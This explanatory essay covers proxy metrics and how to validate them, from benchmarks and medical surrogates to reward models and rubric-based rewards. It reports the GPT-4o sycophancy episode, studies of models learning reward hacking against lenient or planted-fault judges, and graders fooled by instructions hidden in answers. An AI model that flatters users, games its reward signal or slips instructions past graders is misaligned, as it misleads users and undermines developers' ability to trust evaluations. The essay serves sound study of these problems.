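| Predictive | Does it predict related facts left out of its computation? | See whether high scores go with fewer warranty claims |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people have good reason to believe about the concept? | Check that products recalled for faults score lower |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Watch how sellers respond |
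| External | Does it work elsewhere? | Develop it on kettles and try it on books |

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree, so these tests provide evidence rather than a pass or fail result. Comparing a proxy with other measures can be misleading if they all have the same fault. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, but that agreement would provide no evidence about false arrests or crimes that led to no arrest. In the shop, star ratings and written reviews come from the same minority of customers who leave feedback, so their agreement is weak evidence about everyone else.

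Predictive validity is also easy to confuse with the usual test in machine learning, which checks a model's predictions on data held back from training. If the shop trains a model to predict star ratings and it does well on held-back products, the shop knows that the model predicts star ratings but still doesn't know whether star ratings predict satisfaction.

AI researchers face the same problem when they measure their own systems, because a benchmark is a set of tasks that stands in for an ability such as reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well language model benchmarks support the claims people make with them. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445.

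Of these papers, 78% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their test items from easily available data, and another 27% took some. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

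Bean and colleagues explain how test questions chosen for convenience can mislead. Students sit the American mathematics exam AIME without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Even GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the researchers judge generally valid, tests reading and arithmetic along with reasoning. Models also did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that the models had seen some of the originals in training.

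The review's own measurements were noisy. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, but so many papers fail to report uncertainty that modest coding errors would hardly change the conclusion.

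Some researchers now test validity statistically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the idea that scores on different mathematical reasoning benchmarks should correlate across models, because they reflect the same ability. They should correlate less with scores on benchmarks for other abilities. If mathematics scores correlate as strongly with reading scores as with each other, they may reflect something more general than mathematical ability.

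### When health costs stood in for health needs

American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health problems. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that patients who need more care cost more.

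They had unusually good access, obtaining the algorithm's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with medical records of how ill the patients turned out to be. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

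Among patients at the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. Yet Black and White patients with equal scores went on to have roughly equal costs, so the algorithm predicted its proxy well, and testing its cost predictions on new patients would have revealed little wrong. Black patients were sicker at the same score because their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this difference to barriers such as transport and work, and to how the health system treats Black patients and how far they trust it.

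To estimate how the gap affected patients, they simulated removing it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The swaps used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, information no algorithm could have in advance, so a second experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

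| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did fairly well even on the outcomes it had not been trained to predict, so a team that compared only their overall performance could have justified choosing any of them. But the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with one proxy as with another. Doctors who reviewed the original scores did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

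The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the difference by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. It includes only diagnosed conditions, so patients who see doctors less may be sicker than their records show, and the true gap could be larger. The study also does not test the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. The evidence against cost as a measure of need is still very strong, because the blood tests are consistent with the diagnoses and the manufacturer found the same gap in far more data.

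### Why correlation is not enough

Health costs looked like a sensible proxy for health needs because the two are closely correlated. But a proxy can correlate closely with the goal across a population and still be badly wrong about one group. The correlation also doesn't show what will happen to the goal when somebody changes the proxy. Kettles listed with many photographs may have happier buyers because careful sellers make good kettles and also take good pictures, but adding photographs to the listing for a bad kettle would not improve the kettle.

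Chains of correlations are even weaker. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, observes that tall people tend to be better at basketball, and so do well-coordinated people, but that taller people tend to be less well coordinated. For any three quantities A, B and C, if A and B have correlation r and B and C have correlation s, the correlation between A and C can be as low as

rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

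With r = s = 0.7, the lowest possible correlation between the proxy and the goal is −0.02. In the shop, early ratings could correlate at 0.7 with survey answers, and survey answers at 0.7 with the views of all buyers, while the ratings were uncorrelated with those views. The shop cannot rule out this worst case from the two correlations alone, though it is not the likely one.

Medical researchers worked on this problem long before online shops did. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome such as death, which would take longer to observe. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, reports, he required that a test for "no effect of the treatment on the surrogate" also be a valid test for "no effect on the true endpoint". The central condition is

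λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the rate at which patients reach the true endpoint at time t, S is the surrogate's history up to then, and Z is the treatment they received. Once a doctor knows the surrogate's history, also knowing the treatment must not improve predictions of the endpoint. The surrogate must also predict the endpoint, and a treatment effect on the surrogate must change the average risk of reaching the endpoint.

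The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows what can happen when a treatment improves only the surrogate. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The CAST researchers checked that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient, then gave some patients encainide or flecainide and others a placebo. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that the drugs more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo.

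For the shop, Prentice's condition would mean that once it knows a product's ratings, it learns nothing more about customers' satisfaction from knowing which ranking led them to the product. A ranking that favours sellers who pester buyers for five-star ratings would violate this condition.

Hardly any proxy could meet this condition in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes it as a very high and probably unrealistic standard, because the surrogate would have to account for the whole relationship between treatment and outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. A more modest test is whether, across many past trials, treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome, and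 by how much.

### Testing a proxy on past experiments

Large online firms are well placed to do this test because they have run thousands of randomised experiments. For each one, they can compare the effect on a quick measure with the effect on the result they ultimately want, if they tracked users for long enough to measure the second effect.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to estimate a treatment's long-run effect from several short-run outcomes. Analysts use older data to fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the short-run ones, then apply it to everyone in a new experiment and compare the average predictions for the treated and control groups. Using several short-run outcomes helps because a treatment may affect the long-run outcome by several routes. The method still assumes that the short-run outcomes cover all those routes,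 which is close to Prentice's condition, and that the relationship in the older data still holds. In a Californian job-training experiment, Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on 200 experiments at Netflix. Predictions made from 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as the effects measured after 63 days about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is high partly because many changes to a mature product have no detectable effect, and both methods will usually agree about those. But among changes with a significant benefit at 63 days, the early prediction missed between a fifth and about a third. Sixty-three days is also a fairly short period for measuring long-term effects.

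Comparing effects across experiments has a statistical trap. A firm never sees a true effect, only an estimate that includes noise, and it usually estimates both effects from the same users. The covariance between the estimates, which measures how far they move together, is then

Cov(estimated effects) = Cov(true effects) + Cov(noise)

If the group that receives the change happens to contain more keen shoppers, it will click more and buy more, so both estimated effects rise even if the change did nothing. Over many small experiments, this alone can make clicks look like an excellent proxy for purchases. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and estimate the effect on clicks from one half and on purchases from the other. The noise in the two halves is then independent, so its covariance is zero on average. Another remedy is to estimate the covariance of the noise from the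 differences between individual users and subtract it from the covariance of the estimated effects.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) use a correction of this kind in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*. They combine several quick measures into one weighted proxy and show that the best weights depend on the size of the new experiment. A steady measure that tracks the goal loosely can be more useful in a small experiment than a noisy one that tracks it closely, but the closer measure becomes the better choice as the experiment grows.

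The shop could keep customers in their experimental groups for three months after each change to its ranking, then compare the effect on early ratings with the effect on survey answers. After forty such experiments, it would know how often a change that improved early ratings also improved survey answers. The result would apply only to the kinds of change it had tried, and any bias in the survey would also bias the result.

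The travel site Booking.com tested whether a model's accuracy is a good proxy for its business value, as machine learning teams often assume. Kästner reports that in many experiments, more accurate models did not bring more hotel bookings. The original study, *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* by Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), compared 23 pairs of old and new models in randomised experiments. The correlation between the gain in accuracy on past data and the gain in business value was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27. With so few pairs, the study can't exclude a modest positive relationship. Each new model also had to beat one that had already succeeded, which may have left little to gain. Still, a team at Booking.com could not have used accuracy on past data to decide which model to launch.

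### Whether everything that matters can be measured

All these tests need a better measurement to compare the proxy with. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, argues that one is possible even for goals that seem unmeasurable. In Kästner's summary, his reasoning is that anything people care about must make a detectable difference, and if they can detect it even partly, they can tell more of it from less and so assign it numbers. The argument depends on a modest definition of measurement, "a quantitatively expressed reduction of uncertainty based on one or more observations". By this definition, a survey of thirty buyers is a measurement, even though it leaves plenty of doubt.

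Hubbard also accepts that some measurements cost more than they are worth. In Kästner's example, an employer hiring a developer can look at grades, ask experts to judge past work, set a trial task, or hire several candidates for a trial period. Each step gives the employer more information but costs more, and how far the employer should go depends on how much a better decision is worth.

The usual objection to proxies is that, in practice, people choose what is easy to measure. Kästner describes this as the streetlight effect, named after a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped them a block away. A team with a chatbot may count messages because the logs already contain them, and treat a long conversation as a sign that the customer is satisfied. Manheim gives a similar case from nutrition, where fat intake was easy to understand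 and record but misleading, because different fats have different effects on health. He also warns that managers can forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in and treat it as the goal itself. Rewarding people or training models on such a number causes further problems, because the proxy then becomes a target.

This objection doesn't refute Hubbard's argument, because bad habits of measurement don't show that good measurement is impossible. The argument is weaker when goals are incoherent. Caring about a goal doesn't give people the shared standard they need to say which of two results is better, and Manheim points out that a committee with conflicting aims may have none. The definition also assumes that when an observation reduces uncertainty, it brings the estimate closer to the truth. The shop with 10,000 biased answers had become more certain but was still wrong by 16 points.

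Hubbard's argument is stronger for a shop that has already said whose judgement counts and when, and his reasoning about cost also answers the streetlight problem. The shop can rank kettles by early ratings every day, because those ratings are cheap, and spend money on a small, careful survey to check them. Suppose it phones 200 randomly chosen buyers of highly rated kettles and keeps trying until nearly all have answered. The standard error on the share who are glad they bought their kettle would be at most about 3.5 percentage points. That is far too imprecise to rank individual kettles, but the survey would easily show if only half the buyers of kettles rated 4.5 stars were glad they bought them.

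## Proxies learned from human judgement

The shop can calculate a product's score from survey answers. Suppose it also wants a language model to answer customers' questions, such as which kettle to buy in an area with hard water. Nobody can write a formula for how good such an answer is, but most people can read two answers and say which one they prefer. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then use its scores as a proxy for quality when they train the language model.

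### From choices to scores

A reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a number, r. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers a and b to the same question,

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another answer's score.

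Suppose answer a recommends one kettle and warns about limescale, while answer b describes five kettles. The reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a rater will choose a with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. The error for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The error is 0.37 if she chose a and 1.17 if she chose b. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total error over all comparisons, and an unlikely choice changes the scores more than a likely one.

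If 100 raters compare answers a and b and 70 choose a, the error is smallest when r(a) − r(b) = ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If 60 out of 100 prefer b to a third answer, c, the best value of r(b) − r(c) is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Together these differences imply that 78% of raters would choose a over c, although nobody has compared the two. If most raters chose c over a, no set of scores could match all three results.

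Developers usually spread the choices over thousands of pairs instead of collecting so many about one pair. The reward model learns which features of a text are associated with being chosen, and it can then score answers that nobody has rated.

The next step is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it simply: the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and the size of the update depends on each answer's advantage:

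A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

For rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the reward model has learned mostly from answers like the original model's.

### What a choice measures

The shop wanted answers that lead customers to kettles they will be happy with. The data show which of two texts a rater chose, in the time she had and under the instructions she was given. She never buys the kettle, and may have no idea whether the advice about limescale is true. Using the reward model's score as a measure of quality therefore relies on two accuracy assumptions:

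higher score ⇔ raters would choose it ⇔ better answer

As with the model that predicts star ratings, success on held-back choices supports only the link on the left. Testing the link on the right requires outside evidence, such as whether customers who followed the advice were glad they did.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that a single score combines many kinds of quality into a number nobody can inspect. For example, if 70% of raters choose a short answer about a kettle that includes a warning, the score doesn't show whether they liked its brevity or its warning. A language model trained on that score may learn to be brief and drop the warning. Training hard enough against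 any learned score can eventually make the answers worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

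OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

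The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. On Tuesday it published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second account on 2 May, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together the changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

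OpenAI then changed how it approves launches. It said that qualitative judgements about behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would list known limitations when announcing updates and give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

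Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much it contributed to the problem is unknown. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. The episode better supports the narrower conclusion that the A/B test was poorly suited to revealing a fault in the training signal, because the test and the thumbs data both measured largely whether users liked the model at the time. The testers' vague unease was more informative because it came from a different kind of judgement.

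### What an automatic check establishes

For some tasks, a program can check a model's answers in place of human raters. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the outputs (unit testing). The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has worked especially well in mathematics and programming.

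Suppose a shop asks a model for code that lists the ten highest-rated products, and tests it on lists of 20. The code passes every test, but it compares each product with every other one and repeats the same block of instructions in six places. The tests show that the code gives the right output for those lists, but not how it handles ties, unless one of the lists includes one. They also don't show that the code needs about 400 comparisons for 20 products and a trillion for a million products, or that the next programmer will struggle to change it. The shop can add tests for ties and speed, but it can't write a test for whether the design is good.

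In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of this research, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note that a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. "Verifiable" therefore means that a result can be checked, even if the developers' goal, such as sound reasoning or maintainable software, remains unverifiable.

Pass-or-fail rewards also teach a model little when a task is hard. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate how often. If the model writes G answers and each passes with probability p, the chance that all pass or all fail is

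p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each answer has a probability p = 0.1 of being correct and the model samples G = 8 answers to a question, the chance that all of them are wrong is 43%. They then all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Partial credit would help, but somebody has to decide what earns it.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for scoring an answer. Teachers used rubrics long before AI developers did. In AI training, a language model usually acts as the judge: it reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues combine the results as a weighted average:

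reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate doctors should give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shortens the criteria and uses the weights from the researchers' experiments. The two answers are invented. One briefly recommends the safe dose and explains why, and the other works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq at once.

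| Criterion | Weight | Brief, safe answer | Detailed, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes, in full |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose should be partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No | First half only |
| Uses the patient's figures accurately | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Calls the acidosis severe and in need of caution | 0.3 | No | First half only |
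| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | No |

The weights add up to 5.3. The brief answer gives the formula's result without the working or the patient's other figures, and scores 3.6/5.3, or 0.68. A strict judge gives the unsafe answer 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. A lenient judge also credits the two half-met criteria and gives it 0.51. This closes about half the gap with the brief answer, though the advice is no safer.

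The formula also lets points for showing working offset a dangerous dose. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prevent this by setting the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked best in their experiments, but it hides how much each criterion contributed. Jia and colleagues have the judge compare two answers on each criterion, on a scale from −2 to 2, so it never has to give an absolute score.

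Either people or language models can write the criteria. Doctors wrote those for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. For their training data, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per question, guided by a reference answer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write criteria and another to judge by them, and rewards both when the verdict matches a person's choice between two answers. The resulting criteria are easier to read than a reward model's score, but they inherit any mistakes in people's choices.

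### What training with rubrics has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built about 110,000 rubrics by merging criteria from several models and then making them more demanding. They used the rubrics first to choose good answers for a model to imitate, and then as rewards. To train a model to rewrite search queries, Bansal and colleagues asked experts to grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked the judge's scores against the experts' labels before training. Yu and colleagues worked on questions about images. When a criterion had a definite answer, such as a time or a number, one model extracted the value from the response and a program checked it. The extracting model was not given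 the correct value, so it could not copy that value instead.

| Study | Judge | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Same judge giving a 1–10 rating without a rubric | Up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test (both relative) |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | The developer's own trained version of the same 14-billion-parameter model | From 46.7 to 69.3 on HealthBench |
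| Bansal and colleagues | A fixed language model, combined with automatic search measures | Sparse rewards | Up to 6% in how often the top three results contained the answer |
| Yu and colleagues | Programs where possible, otherwise a trained judge | Verifiable rewards alone | 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks |

In a separate comparison on HealthBench, Gunjal and colleagues examined the source of their gain. A model trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and rubrics written without reference answers did about as well, at 32.0%. Rubrics written with reference answers reached 35.9%, and doctors' rubrics 34.8%. Much of the benefit can therefore come from showing the judge what a good answer contains, even if it isn't broken into criteria.

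The large gain that Li and colleagues report also reflects their imitation stage and every other difference from the developer's own training. A fairer test of their rubrics kept the questions from Gunjal and colleagues and replaced only the criteria, which raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. Bansal and colleagues, who work in finance, ran their experiment on general-knowledge questions, so it does not show that the method works on financial documents.

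HealthBench is itself a rubric-based test, and Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both as the training judge and to score the results. Their model could have gained partly by learning what that judge accepts. The smaller improvement on multiple-choice questions is better evidence of a gain in ability, because those questions have known answers.

### Judges that give credit too easily

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared a model judge with human graders on students' chemistry answers. The judge agreed with the graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. On reports by AI research tools, two judges from different companies agreed with each other on 78.5% of criteria. In a test with chatbot conversations, the judge was generally too generous and recognised only 14% of the overlong responses as too long.

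Training makes errors like these systematic, and so more serious than random errors, because the language model learns to write whatever the judge wrongly rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with rubrics from the collection by Li and colleagues. They trained a small model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they asked three more capable models whether the answers really met the criteria that the judge had just started to credit.

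All three models rejected 39% of the weak judge's new credits in medicine at the start of training and 65% by the end. For the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of the cases, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, like the unsafe bicarbonate answer. In most of the rest, it credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

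In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known fault in the judge because the true quality of an answer is usually unknown. In one version, the judge gave a bonus to answers that contained self-praise. A model trained without the bonus improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench, while one trained with it fell to 36.1. The model learned to exploit the fault in six of the eight settings they tried. In the other two, it may have produced the rewarded behaviour too rarely to learn from the bonus.

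Attackers can manipulate an automatic grader by hiding instructions in their answers. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading in law, reports that such attacks fooled rubric-based graders 56.9% of the time on average.

### Criteria that leave something out

A better judge cannot fix a rubric with the wrong criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models compare the original medical model's answers with those of the model trained with the stronger judge. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

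A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while only 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they trained only one model per setting. The judges without a rubric were also AI models and might share blind spots. However, *SoK* notes that models comparing answers tend to favour longer ones, which makes these judges' preference for the original model's shorter answers more convincing.

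In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison by having practising lawyers assess answers to 30 legal tasks. A language model had written the answers at three intended levels of quality. The order from pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while the correlation for rubric scores was 0.150, and scoring took more than twice as long. The gap was smaller for single judgements, where comparisons favoured the intended better answer 66.9% of the time and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. *SoK* points out that nobody had validated these rubrics, and that the levels changed every aspect of quality together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are better suited to detecting those differences.

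A study closer to the shop's problem, *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), compared a seven-part rubric with sales on a Chinese matchmaking platform. One part was clearly related to sales, with an odds ratio of 3.18 after allowing for conversation length (1 would mean no relation). Chen and colleagues report that other parts had almost no relation to sales, so adding them to the total diluted the useful one. Sales are also only a proxy, and a shop that kept just the criteria that predict them might train its assistant to be pushy.

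### Whether criteria make quality checkable

Supporters argue that rubrics replace a vague judgement with questions that people can inspect and answer separately. Gunjal and colleagues provide good evidence for part of this claim. They found that rubrics helped judge models of every size pick the better of two medical answers, and helped small models most. Unlike a single score from a reward model, a rubric also lets developers see which criterion an answer failed, correct the judge on that point, and have a program check some criteria, as Yu and colleagues did.

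The objection to rubrics is that they are also proxies, and they rest on the assumption that an answer meeting more of the weighted criteria is a better answer. Checking each criterion more carefully does not test this assumption. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some possible standard of quality is uncorrelated with the rubric's scores. The proof doesn't show that anyone holds such a standard, so it is weak evidence against a particular rubric. It does count against using one list for every task. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a generic list did worse than criteria written for each question.

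The objection is right about what a rubric can establish, and the results from Mahmoud and colleagues show that it matters in practice, but rubrics can still be useful. They are most convincing when experts can say what an answer must contain and omissions cause most of the harm, as with the dose of bicarbonate. They are less reliable when quality depends on what the writer leaves out or how the whole answer fits together. Developers can check for such failures by comparing some answers without the rubric and by finding out what happened to people who used the answers.

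The shop could use a program to check that each product its kettle assistant recommends is in stock and that the price is right, and a model judge to check that the answer mentions limescale. An answer that listed every kettle in the shop, with correct prices and a paragraph on limescale, would pass all three checks. The shop would have to ask the customers who received such answers to find out that the answers are useless.

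## What optimisation does to a proxy

A proxy can pass every test on existing products and answers and still fail once a system starts to optimise it. Choosing whatever scores highest favours cases whose scores are too high, such as the answer that lists every kettle in the shop. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. Goodhart's law is better known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

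In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, several of which can operate at once. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise all four.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is an imperfect match for the goal, so selecting high scores also selects errors | The top-rated kettle is good, but it also had generous reviewers |
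| Extremal | At extreme scores, the proxy and the goal are no longer related in the usual way | Most products with a perfect 5.0 have only three reviews |
| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the goal | Reminder emails bring in more reviews, but the kettles are no better |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the proxy | A seller buys five-star reviews |

### Value plus error

The simplest model covers only the regressional mechanism. Each product has a true value V and a score S = V + X, where X is an error unrelated to the value. If V and X are both normally distributed with mean 0, the expected value of a product with score s is

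E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If both variances are 1, a product that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, so on average half of its score is luck. Only about one product in 430 scores 4 or higher.

The shop can correct for this if it knows how noisy each score is. Suppose kettle A scores 4 but has few reviews, so its error has a variance of 3. Its expected value is 4 × 1/4 = 1. Kettle B scores 3 with an error variance of 1, so its expected value is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and it should rank above A. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the regressional mechanism is the easiest of the four to overcome, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction.

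In this model, choosing a product with a higher score still raises the value the shop can expect, but that value is lower than the score. A product that scores 6, for example, has an expected value of 3.

### When a few errors are enormous

That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose most errors are small, but a few are very large because some sellers buy thousands of fake reviews. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The table compares normal error with a heavy-tailed error that has the same mean and variance and whose density is 2/(π(1 + x²)²). The products' true values are normally distributed in both cases.

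| Score | Expected value with normal error | Expected value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With normal error, a score of 10 probably combines a value near 5 with an error near 5, because a single draw ten standard deviations from the mean is far rarer than two draws that are each five away. With heavy-tailed error, one huge error is the more likely explanation, so the shop learns almost nothing about the kettle from its score. The best kettles would then be somewhere below the top of the list.

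Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that value and error are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed, and that the value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the shop raises the score it demands, the expected value of the products that pass falls back to the average of all products, which is no better than choosing at random. If the error instead has a light enough tail and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without bound.

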